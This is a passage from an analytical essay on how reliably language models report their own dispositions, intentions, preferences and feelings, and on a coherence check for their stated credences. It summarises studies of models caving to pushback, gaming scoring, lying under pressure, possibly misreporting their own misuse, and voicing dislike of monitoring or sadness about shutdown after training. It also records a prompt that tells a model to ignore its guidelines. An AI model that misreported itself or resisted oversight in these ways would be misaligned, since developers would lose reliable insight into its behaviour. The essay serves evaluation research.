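Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar ran nine tests of behaviour such as caving to pushback, gaming a task's scoring and lying under pressure, and measured how often each model did these things in different situations. They then described the situations to the models and asked them to predict their rates. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", their answers correlated with their own measured rates about as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated better, at 0.35.

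A model that answers questions about its own behavior seems to draw on a general idea of how AI assistants behave. The frontier models in the study were not detectably better at answering these questions accurately than the small ones. A low correlation between a model's answers and its behavior means the answers don't indicate in which situations it is more likely to misbehave. Its report that it rarely lies could still be correct.

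Reports about internal states are harder to check because nobody has an independent record of the state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this by creating the state himself. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity while it processed a word such as "dust", subtracted the average activity for other words, and added the pattern back while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In some failures, the concept still affected the answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and remarked that the ocean was calm.

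With error rates like these, a "yes" has much better support than a "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which at one injection strength detected 10.8% of injections with no false alarms. If half the trials contain an injection, every "yes" is right, but only 53% of "no" answers are. Sixty denials would include about 28 mistakes, compared with two or three in Kyburg's thousand measurements. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. A "yes" would then be right 90% of the time and a "no" 72%.

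The answer format also affects how accurately a model reports on itself. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text and asked three models to name the position or answer "none". The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. Separate groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, influenced whether a model reported a change and which position it named. But LLaMA 3.1 8B correctly located about 72% of injections when the positions were labelled with digits in normal order, and about 27% when they were labelled with number words in shuffled order. Changing the labels doesn't change the injection, so how well a report is supported depends partly on the answer format the evaluator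 chooses.

Researchers dispute what these experiments prove about introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that left the model's internal activity alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference, so the models may be detecting only that something is odd.

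Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words matched or beat the models, so success at this task doesn't require access to internal states. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense, though they don't rule it out. Zou and colleagues use a weaker standard, and count detecting an internally caused change as introspection if the model's report depends on the change in the right way.

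For Kyburg's argument, the dispute mainly affects which statement has support. "Something about my state is unusual" can be well supported when "someone altered my internal activity" isn't. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar gap between noticing an injection and naming the injected concept in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). Models that detected an anomaly but couldn't identify the concept often made up a common, concrete one such as "apple".

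Models' ratings of their own feelings have the weakest support. *Don't Ask* used probes to read four states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) from the internal activity of eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, across 100 conversations of ten turns each. After every turn, the researchers also asked each model to rate the state from 0 to 9. Even where the ratings were significantly related to the state measured before the question, that state explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. The state measured just after the question explained 13.6%. Asking for a rating shifted the probe readings by a median of about three standard deviations, and a neutral question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as far.

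The ratings weren't arbitrary, since pushing a model's activity along a probe's direction moved the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points. But a developer can learn almost nothing from them about the model's state before anyone asked.

### When errors share a cause

An author who checks each claim in a book separately has little reason to think that a mistake on page 10 makes a mistake on page 200 more likely. But a mistake in one of a model's self-reports gives reason to suspect others, because one stage of training can shape many of them at once.

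Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human psychological questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores between models, and that dimension partly reflected how readily a model claims inner experience. This gives some indication of how one model's errors are correlated, but doesn't measure it, because the figure describes differences between models.

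Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made 62 of them more inclined to describe themselves as warm, absorbed and finding meaning in things. On average, it had little effect on claims of distress or loss of control. However, larger models made fewer such claims than smaller ones after post-training, a pattern absent before it.

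A narrower intervention can have the same kind of effect. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained models on text containing claims of consciousness. The trained models also expressed sadness about shutdown, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, none of which the training text mentioned.

The wording of a question is another shared cause. Blandfort and Pawar found that asking a model about itself, instead of about AI agents in general, lowered its estimates of harmful behaviour by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all sixty questions begin "Would you ...", the same flattering bias can affect every answer. *Don't Ask* found that ratings of the four feelings tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.23. The states that probes measured before the question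 were slightly negatively correlated, so something about the act of rating seems to have linked the ratings.

If the model's errors share a cause, its closing remark is less probable than it would be with independent errors, but the shared cause has a larger effect once somebody finds a mistake. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model's trained self-description fits it well, in which case each answer has a 99% chance of being right. If the description fits badly, each answer has only a 59% chance. Overall, each answer is still 95% likely to be right.

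With independent errors, learning that the answer about pushback is wrong leaves each of the other fifty-nine answers 95% likely to be right. With the shared cause, it raises the probability that the whole self-description fits badly from 10% to 82% and lowers the probability that any other answer is right to about 66%. The developer should then expect about twenty more mistakes instead of three. An author can sensibly correct one mistake and keep the rest, but doing so would be a serious error when the answers share a cause of error.

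A consistency check can also miss errors that share a cause, because answers based on a false but coherent self-description will agree with each other. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that giving models a persona made their self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports.

### Dispositions

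A report about a disposition is a prediction of how the model will behave, so it can be more or less probable, like any other belief about the world. Kyburg's defence applies if the evidence is good enough and the errors are independent enough. Measurement can provide evidence of that quality, but introspection currently doesn't.

Suppose a developer measures how often a model keeps a correct answer when users push back, in each of sixty school subjects, and puts the results in the prompt. For each subject, the model reports, "I keep a correct answer at least 80% of the time", and given the measurements, each report is 95% likely to be true. The remaining doubt comes from the limited number of questions in each subject, so the errors are independent. The model can reasonably affirm all sixty reports and add that at least one is probably wrong. A school that wants help with chemistry needs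 only the chemistry report, and would gain nothing if the model withdrew it to make the set consistent.

The defence may fail once the developer retrains the model, because all sixty reports could go out of date together. Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training improved some self-predictions but also changed how the models behaved, so they partly described their earlier behaviour.

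### Intentions and policies

"I will pay this claim today" usually expresses an intention, though it can be a prediction. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions should satisfy *agglomeration*, which means that someone who intends to do A and intends to do B should be able to combine these into one intention to do both, without conflicting with their beliefs about what is possible. People use intentions to plan, and a plan is no use if its parts can't be carried out together.

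Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds has approved a hundred claims of $50 each, but the account holds $4,950, enough for ninety-nine. The agent will pay claims in random order until the money runs out, so each customer has a 99% chance of being paid today. Kyburg would let the agent believe of each customer that they will be paid today, while also believing that one will go unpaid. But the agent can't reasonably *intend* to pay all hundred today, because it knows the account won't cover them. Telling every customer "I will pay you today" would therefore be a faulty plan, even though each payment is very likely. The agent has to ask for more money, postpone a claim or tell customers that payment depends on funds.

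Agglomeration allows *trying* for several incompatible things. In one of Bratman's examples, a person plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and knows that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. The player can sensibly aim at both, because that improves the chance of hitting one, but shouldn't plan on hitting both.

One objection is that the preface paradox also arises for intentions. A busy person with sixty errands may intend to do every one and still expect to forget something. She would violate a strict reading of agglomeration, because her plan can't fully succeed if her expectation is true. It seems better to distinguish an expected slip from a known obstacle. She can do all sixty errands if nothing goes wrong, and her expectation gives her a reason to write a list. The refund agent will fall short even if it does everything right. On this reading, agglomeration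 rules out any set of intentions, large or small, that a model knows it can't carry out together, but it allows a model to admit that it may fail to do some of what it intends.

"I would keep a correct answer if a user objected" may be a forecast of the model's behaviour or a statement of policy. An evaluator who doesn't ask which it is can't tell whether Kyburg's defence applies.

A model's stated intentions may also not last long enough to form a plan. Kocielnik and colleagues asked eleven models about their intentions and attitudes towards specific tasks, then gave them those tasks in the same conversation. Excluding a test of implicit bias, the average correlation between report and behaviour was 0.40, within the range found in people. When the report and the task came in separate conversations, the correlation fell sharply for yielding to social pressure but persisted for some behaviour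 that depended less on the immediate prompt. If an intention disappears when a conversation ends, conflicting intentions from different conversations were never parts of one plan. The conflict is still a problem for the developer, because a customer in each conversation may be relying on what the model said.

### Preferences

Wanting two things doesn't commit anyone to wanting them together. A person can want to spend the evening at the cinema and also want to spend it at home. Similarly, a model can say it would like to translate next and also that it would like to write a poem next. Neither closure nor agglomeration applies until the model decides what to do.

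Suppose a model reports that it prefers translation to coding, coding to poetry, and poetry to translation. No ranking fits all three reports, so if the model has a ranking, at least one report is false. In that case, three reports are too few for Kyburg's defence to apply if the model claims to be 95% sure of each. But the model's preferences might be circular. All three reports would then be accurate, and any fault would be in the preferences. Only the model's choices between tasks could help a developer tell these cases apart.

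In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) compared a model's reports with its choices in a setting where they knew the correct preferences. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of a hundred fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character ranked the options using hidden weights for five features, such as noise and price. The model saw only example choices during training. At an early stage, the weights implied by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore have orderly preferences for some time before it can describe them accurately.

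The researchers then looked for a sign of accurate reporting inside the models. They built 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured how far each model used the same trained components for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The two groups overlapped, so a model's score isn't enough to establish whether it reports accurately. The models had also learned these preferences for invented characters, and it is not yet known whether the method works for preferences a model states as its own.

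### Feelings

Asking a model about its feelings can change the state it is asked to report. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a conversation. In one, the developer asks the model to rate its happiness, and it answers 7 out of 9. In the other, the developer first asks how long its last reply was, then asks for the rating, and it answers 3. These answers may not contradict each other. *Don't Ask* found that even a neutral question displaces the probed states, so the two numbers could each fit the model's state when it answered. If so, combining them into "I am happy and I am not happy" would misrepresent the reports, because they describe different moments.

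If the developer meant both questions to measure the model's state before either was asked, the two ratings can't both be right, and Kyburg's argument doesn't excuse the conflict because there are only two reports. The developer also can't apply Kyburg's arithmetic to the ratings. A happiness rating of 7 out of 9 isn't a credence of 7/9, so the missing two points don't represent doubt.

### Other explanations for a conflict

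Each of these examples assumes that the model has some disposition, intention, preference or feeling to report, but sometimes there may be no stable state to report. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, asked a Gemini model twelve questions thirty times each and measured how much the main claim of its answers varied in meaning. On a scale where 0 means no variation, the score was 0.343 for questions prompting it to report subjective experience, 0.192 for philosophical questions and 0.105 for questions with a checkable answer. Answers can vary in meaning without contradicting one another, and the model's output was partly random by design. But if a model's claims about its experience change when the question stays the same, they may not reflect any actual state of the model.

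In other cases the answer is stable until the context changes. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant model about consciousness in several ways, 25 times each.

| Prompt | Denied consciousness | Asserted it |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you conscious?" | 23 | 2 |
| The same, in one word without hedging | 15 | 9 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore its guidelines | 6 | 19 |

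When Šekrst asked the model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. She counted phrases in the training data and traced the denials to the example dialogues that taught the model to act as an assistant. The phrase "As an AI language model" appeared more than two thousand times per billion words or word fragments in those dialogues, but less than once per billion in the general text she searched.

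Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence for what it states only if "I" refers to the system producing it and the report depends on the state it describes, so a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained assertion. On her account, the conflict between the model's "yes" and "no" shows which prompts trigger which habit, and the model need not hold contradictory beliefs. Her results come from a very small model. Larger assistants with more training may answer more consistently, though that consistency could itself come from training.

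A model might also give conflicting reports because some of them are insincere. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) looked for signs of this in models with up to 120 billion parameters. The models consistently denied being sentient, and classifiers trained to read beliefs from internal activity gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

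Reports about injected concepts are less reassuring. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, then asked the model whether an injection had occurred. It almost always answered "no", although its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which faded before the output. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could access such information, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with few extra false alarms. The document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

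A model's denial can conflict with a signal inside the model without any attempt to deceive. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found components in Gemma that produce "no" by default unless other components detect enough of a disturbance to suppress them. A weak disturbance could therefore leave a trace inside the model without being strong enough to prevent the "no".

Blandfort and Pawar met the same difficulty in a test of misuse under pressure. Models denied that they or any other named model would misbehave, so their answers didn't predict their behaviour. When asked about AI agents in general, they gave graded answers that carried some information about their own behaviour. The models evidently had relevant knowledge that they didn't apply to themselves. The experiments couldn't fully settle whether the models were misreporting strategically or just didn't know that the general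 pattern included them.

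## A check that does not assume closure

"Yes" and "no" answers often can't distinguish a coherent model from an incoherent one, so a fair check has to collect credences. It also needs a rule for deciding which inconsistent sets of beliefs are faults. The rule comes from Kyburg's limit on how much certainty a conjunction can lose, and recent experiments on language models show how to ask the questions. The check combines these published results, but it isn't an established method and nobody has tested it as a whole.

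### Asking the questions

The evaluator asks each question in a new conversation, because a model that sees related questions together can make its probabilities consistent. A developer who relies on separate answers needs to know whether those are consistent too. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a stock's next daily return falling within a certain range. When the model answered one question at a time, a trader betting against its probabilities could guarantee an average profit of 0.2% of the amount staked. When it answered all 14 together, the profit fell to about what rounding would produce.

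The conversations should otherwise be alike, with the same system instructions every time, since two self-reports about different contexts can both be true. They should also contain no irrelevant remarks. In the stock experiment, even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning made the forecasts less coherent.

Each question also needs several wordings, because repeating one wording may reveal little. For example, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Changing the format can reveal much more. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) put the same statements to Qwen2.5-7B as yes-or-no questions in Russian and as true-or-false questions in English. For 13% of the statements, the credences implied by the model's first-word probabilities differed by more than 0.5 between the two versions.

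Dragonevskiy traces part of this problem to training on text. Suppose 70% of formal texts assert a claim and 30% of informal texts do. A model that imitates text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 0.7 when the question is formal and 0.3 when it is informal. Both numbers correctly predict how often such texts assert the claim, but a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference.

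If two wordings get answers as far apart as 0.9 and 0.3, the evaluator should report the disagreement as a separate fault. Averaging the answers would produce 0.6, a credence the model never gave. Smaller differences are normal. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that equivalent prompts about the same fixed answers shifted stated confidence by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. When answers differ by only that much, the evaluator can average them.

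### Adding up the doubts

If several statements can't all be true, coherent doubts about them must add up to at least 1. The evaluator finds the smallest inconsistent subset, adds up the model's stated doubts about the statements in it, and flags the subset if the total is below 1.

In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 on their scale, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. Its doubts that the return will fall outside the two narrow ranges are therefore 0.4000 and 0.3833, and its doubt that the return will fall inside the wide range is 0.1833. Those three outcomes can't occur together, so the doubts should add up to at least 1, but they add up to only 0.967. Dividing the shortfall of 0.033 by the three statements gives 0.011, and at least one of the probabilities must change by at least that much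 to restore coherence.

Testing only the smallest inconsistent subset can miss a failure, because a larger one may have less total doubt. For example, a list might contain three conflicting statements at 60%, which have a total doubt of 1.2 and pass, and four other conflicting statements at 95%, which have a total doubt of 0.2 and fail. The evaluator therefore has to test every minimal inconsistent set, but can skip sets with extra statements, since adding a statement cannot lower the total doubt.

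When options are mutually exclusive, the evaluator must also add up the credences in them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' total confidence in the four options of a multiple-choice question, which should be 100%. When the assistant appeared to have given the answer itself, the total ranged from about 198% to 315%. At 315%, the average option gets 79%, so two average options have a total doubt of 0.42 and the check flags them. At 198%, two average options have a total doubt of 1.01 and pass, although the four credences are plainly too high. If the evaluator knows the logical relations among all the questions, Andrews and Sarkar's linear program covers every case at once.

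The sum of doubts detects only credences that are too high, so the check must also test whether the credences in a statement and its negation add up to exactly 1.

No model's numbers will satisfy these rules exactly, so the check needs a margin for the rewording noise that Potash measured. Suppose answers to one question typically vary by s between wordings, and the evaluator averages over m wordings. If the variation is independent between questions, the random error in the sum of k doubts is about s√(k/m), and twice that is a reasonable margin. With three statements, three wordings and s = 0.08, the margin is 0.16, so the evaluator flags a total doubt below 0.84.

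When a list passes these tests, the evaluator then asks how likely it is that all the statements are true and how likely it is that at least one is false. The first answer must lie between the floor and the ceiling for a conjunction. The second must lie between the highest single doubt and the total doubt, or 1 if the total doubt exceeds 1. The two answers must also add up to 1.

It is better to present the list as somebody else's. In the multiple-choice experiment, total confidence was lower, at 135% to 243%, when the answer appeared to come from the user.

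Any probability within those limits is coherent, but the one the model gives is still useful. If it gives each of sixty answers a 95% probability of being right, a 5% probability that all are right implies that its errors are roughly independent. A 50% probability implies that its errors tend to occur together, which a developer can check against test results.

In pseudocode, the whole check is:

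```
for each statement A:
    ask for the probability of A in m wordings,
        each in a new conversation
    if the answers are far apart: flag A as unstable
    credence[A] = average answer
    doubt[A] = 1 - credence[A]

for each statement A and its negation:
    if |credence[A] + credence[not A] - 1| > margin:
        flag the pair

for each group of mutually exclusive statements:
    if sum of credences > 1 + margin: flag the group

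for each minimal inconsistent set S, smallest first:
    if sum of doubts in S < 1 - margin: flag S

for each remaining list L:
    D = sum of doubts in L
    p_all  = stated probability that all of L is true
    p_some = stated probability that some of L is false
    flag L if, by more than the margin,
        p_all is outside [max(0, 1 - D), lowest credence]
        or p_some is outside [highest doubt, min(1, D)]
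        or p_all + p_some differs from 1
```

### Three cases

Three sets of self-reports show how this check differs from the two usual kinds. A closure-based check records each confident answer as a "yes" and flags any set of answers that can't all be true. A pairs-only check looks for two answers that contradict each other.

In the first case, a model gives 90% to "I would keep a correct answer if a user objected" and 90% to "I would not".

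In the second, it gives 90% to each of three statements about its scores on a fixed set of tests: that it scores higher in chemistry than in history, higher in history than in law, and higher in law than in chemistry. The three can't all be true, because test scores, unlike preferences, can't run in a circle. Any two could be true together, so the conflict appears only when the evaluator considers all three.

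In the third case, the model gives sixty answers, each at 95% confidence, and ends with a statement, also at 95% confidence, that at least one of them is wrong.

| Self-reports | Closure-based check | Pairs-only check | Sum-of-doubts check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory pair, 90% each | Flags | Flags | Flags: credences add up to 1.8 |
| Three test-score comparisons, 90% each | Flags | Passes | Flags: total doubt is 0.3 |
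| Sixty answers and the closing remark, 95% each | Flags | Passes | Passes: total doubt is 3.05 |

The pairs-only check misses a real fault in the second case. The three credences can average at most 2/3 if they are coherent, so at least one of them is too high by 0.23 or more. In the third case, the closure-based check wrongly flags a remark that the model's credences support.

A long list can still fail the sum-of-doubts check. If the model's stated confidence were 99% in each of the sixty answers and 95% in the closing remark, the doubts would total 0.65, below the required minimum of 1. With sixty-one statements and three wordings, however, the margin is about nine times the typical variation between wordings, so the evaluator could flag this list only if that variation were less than about four percentage points.

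### Passing by hedging

A model can pass nearly all of this check by answering 50% to everything. A statement and its negation then add up to 1, every inconsistent set has a total doubt of at least 1, and 50% is within the limits for both questions about the list. The model would fail only the rule for exclusive options. An extremely confident model can pass too. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one exact outcome is perfectly coherent, however absurd the outcome.

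Dragonevskiy saw both failures when he trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to be coherent. He rewarded correct answers to factual questions and penalised the model whenever a trader could profit from conflicts between its credences. Conflicts between its credences in statements and in their negations almost disappeared, but two of the four training runs ended with the model guessing on questions that required several steps. Some of its credences had collapsed to 0.5, and others had become extreme and were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

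He then added a penalty for the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, using statements he knew to be true or false. Eight of ten runs now met his standard for stability. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained without the coherence penalty.

An evaluator should therefore publish an accuracy score next to the result of the check. For self-reports, this is possible wherever the developer has measured the behaviour. If a kind of report is right 95% of the time, a model that states 95% confidence has an expected squared penalty of about 0.05, and one that states 50% has a penalty of 0.25. The score should measure more than calibration, because a model that gave its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer would be well calibrated, but nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to trust.

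Dragonevskiy also scores how informative a credence is, using *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty:

informativeness of p = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 0 for a credence of 50%, about 0.03 for 60%, 0.71 for 95%, and 1 for certainty. A high score is good only if the model has grounds for certainty. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 on almost every group of statements. SmolLM3-3B scored 0.34 to 0.48 higher on statements about the real world than on statements about invented things, which is much more sensible. An evaluator could make a similar comparison by including questions about the model that it can't answer, such as whether it took part in an even number of conversations yesterday.

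### Yes-or-no answers and long lists

When a model has answered only "yes" or "no", the evaluator has no doubts to add up and must assume an acceptance threshold. For example, accepting all three test-score comparisons is certain to be a fault only if that threshold is at least 2/3.

An evaluator could estimate the threshold by asking about chances that the model can calculate. For example, the evaluator could describe bags in which 60, 70, 80 or 90 of 100 balls are red, and ask whether a ball drawn at random will be red. The lowest proportion at which the model answers "yes" suggests its threshold. But the model may use a different threshold for questions about itself, and on Kyburg's account it should if the stakes are different.

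Yes-or-no records are also less stable than they look. Meyer and colleagues found that switching between equivalent prompts moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. At that rate, between two and five of the sixty answers would switch between "yes" and "no" without any change in the model.

Finding the inconsistent sets is a separate problem. Sixty statements form 1,770 pairs, 34,220 triples and more than a million billion groups of nineteen. If every doubt is 0.05, the evaluator can ignore groups of twenty or more, but smaller groups could still fail the check. Dragonevskiy notes that checking groups up to a fixed size is manageable, whereas checking the coherence of a whole set is NP-complete, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

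The easiest solution is to write the questions in groups whose logical relations are known in advance, as Andrews and Sarkar did with their ranges of stock returns. This doesn't help with statements a model makes freely in conversation. Dragonevskiy trained a small program to look for conflicts it could profit from, without telling it which were genuine. It learned to place 75% of its bets on genuine conflicts, up from about half, but he hasn't tried it on ordinary text.

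With any method, a pass applies only to the questions asked. Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence when they added questions about two stocks together to their questions about each stock separately.

### Confidence that may be invented

The check depends on numbers that a model may make up. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that four families of open models were more confident when they fabricated an answer than when they answered correctly. When one correct and one fabricated answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher confidence only 28% to 36% of the time. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and some replies contained no usable number. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) concludes that the internal components behind inflated confidence respond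 to the answer the model has committed to, and hardly at all to whether it is right.

Meyer and colleagues found more encouraging evidence when two models answered 100 trivia questions: stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 94% to 96% of the time. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence comes from a separate judgement, made after it answers, of how well the answer fits the question. If so, stated confidence is a real assessment of the answer, though possibly a poor one.

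This objection weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a flag. If a model gives 90% to each of three statements that can't all be true, at least one number is too high, however the model produced it. But if sixty answers at 95% pass, the developer learns little unless about 95% of such answers are right. The developer should therefore measure accuracy on questions with known answers before running this check.

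Evaluators can't safely replace a model's stated confidence with a count of how often it gives the same answer when asked a question many times, because it may repeat the same error. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that 68.4% of post-trained models' confident errors were rigid, meaning that the same made-up name or thing returned in repeated samples. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem on a small scale. For four of one model's nine errors, three further samples all supported the error.

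### When closure is a fair demand

One can reject closure as a general rule and still require it for a particular purpose. Suppose an AI agent gives an engineer five findings about a failed server and recommends an expensive repair that makes sense only if all five are true. The engineer would be acting on the conjunction, so the agent should either affirm it or identify the finding it doubts. If the repair requires 95% confidence in the conjunction, 99% confidence in each finding is enough, because the chance that at least one is false is then at most 5%.

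The sum-of-doubts limit also applies to long chains of reasoning, and Dragonevskiy extends it to models that are only roughly coherent. Suppose a model starts from a premise with a doubt of 0.02 and takes ten steps. Each step adds one new premise with a doubt of at most 0.01, and the model's credences may miss the exact limit by 0.005 at each step. The doubt in the conclusion can then reach 0.02 + 10 × 0.015 = 0.17. A user who needs 95% confidence has reason to ask for more certain premises or a shorter argument.

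Closure is also reasonable when a user tells the model to take certain statements as given. If the user says "assume that all three clauses of this contract are valid", each of those statements has zero doubt within that exercise. Any inconsistent set of such statements has a total doubt of 0, so the check flags it whatever its size. When nothing is uncertain, the check is the same as an ordinary test of deductive consistency.

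As the refund agent example showed, a user can also demand that a model's commitments be jointly consistent, however confident the model is of each one.

### Training a model towards closure

A developer who treats every inconsistent set as a fault may train the model to avoid inconsistency. The model with sixty answers could most easily become consistent by dropping its closing remark, which would change one statement out of sixty-one and correct none of the mistakes. Training for full closure would also reward the model for affirming that all sixty answers are right, which is very unlikely to be true if the errors are independent.

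The model could instead give fewer answers, which is the second remedy Makinson considers for an author who expects mistakes. If the errors are independent, it could keep only two of the sixty at a threshold of 0.9. Better checking would let the model keep its answers and stay honest, but rewarding consistency doesn't make the model check anything.

No one seems to have directly tested how closure training affects admissions of error, but *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) shows how such an effect could arise. Many training methods draw several responses from a model and train it on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if responses with higher scores are more likely to show some bad behaviour, this selection makes the behaviour more common. Suppose the model includes its closing remark in half of its responses, and responses without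 the remark always get a higher closure score. If the developer keeps the best of three, the chosen response includes the remark only when all three do, which happens one time in eight.

Africa and Mani applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. The training usually made models game the reward less, but it tended to make them more willing to confirm a user's wrong answer. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced this willingness. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes faults that vary from one response to the next and strengthens stable ones. The repeated errors in *The Alignment Paradox* suggest that overconfidence is often stable.

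There are still good reasons to train for consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures, such as changing an answer to please a user, are visible only when someone compares several responses. They want to extend consistency training to models' descriptions of themselves, but say it also needs an objective tied to the truth to rule out trivial solutions.

That second objective matters especially for self-reports. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a method that trains a model's stated rules and its behaviour to agree. If a model's stated rule is to refuse a request but it complies, the training may make it refuse or may relax the rule, and either change improves agreement equally. Likewise, if a model reports that it gives in under pressure but denies doing so in every particular case, either correcting the denials or withdrawing the general report could make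 it consistent.

Training on credences does not pressure the model to withdraw a justified admission. A penalty like Dragonevskiy's does not punish the closing remark, because the remark is coherent with the sixty answers, and his accuracy term rewards the model for making it when it is true. The developer should keep some questions out of training, since Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy consistency checks without improving its forecasts. The developer can test candour separately by collecting many batches of sixty answers, asking the model each time how likely it is that at least one is wrong, and comparing the replies with how many batches contain a mistake.
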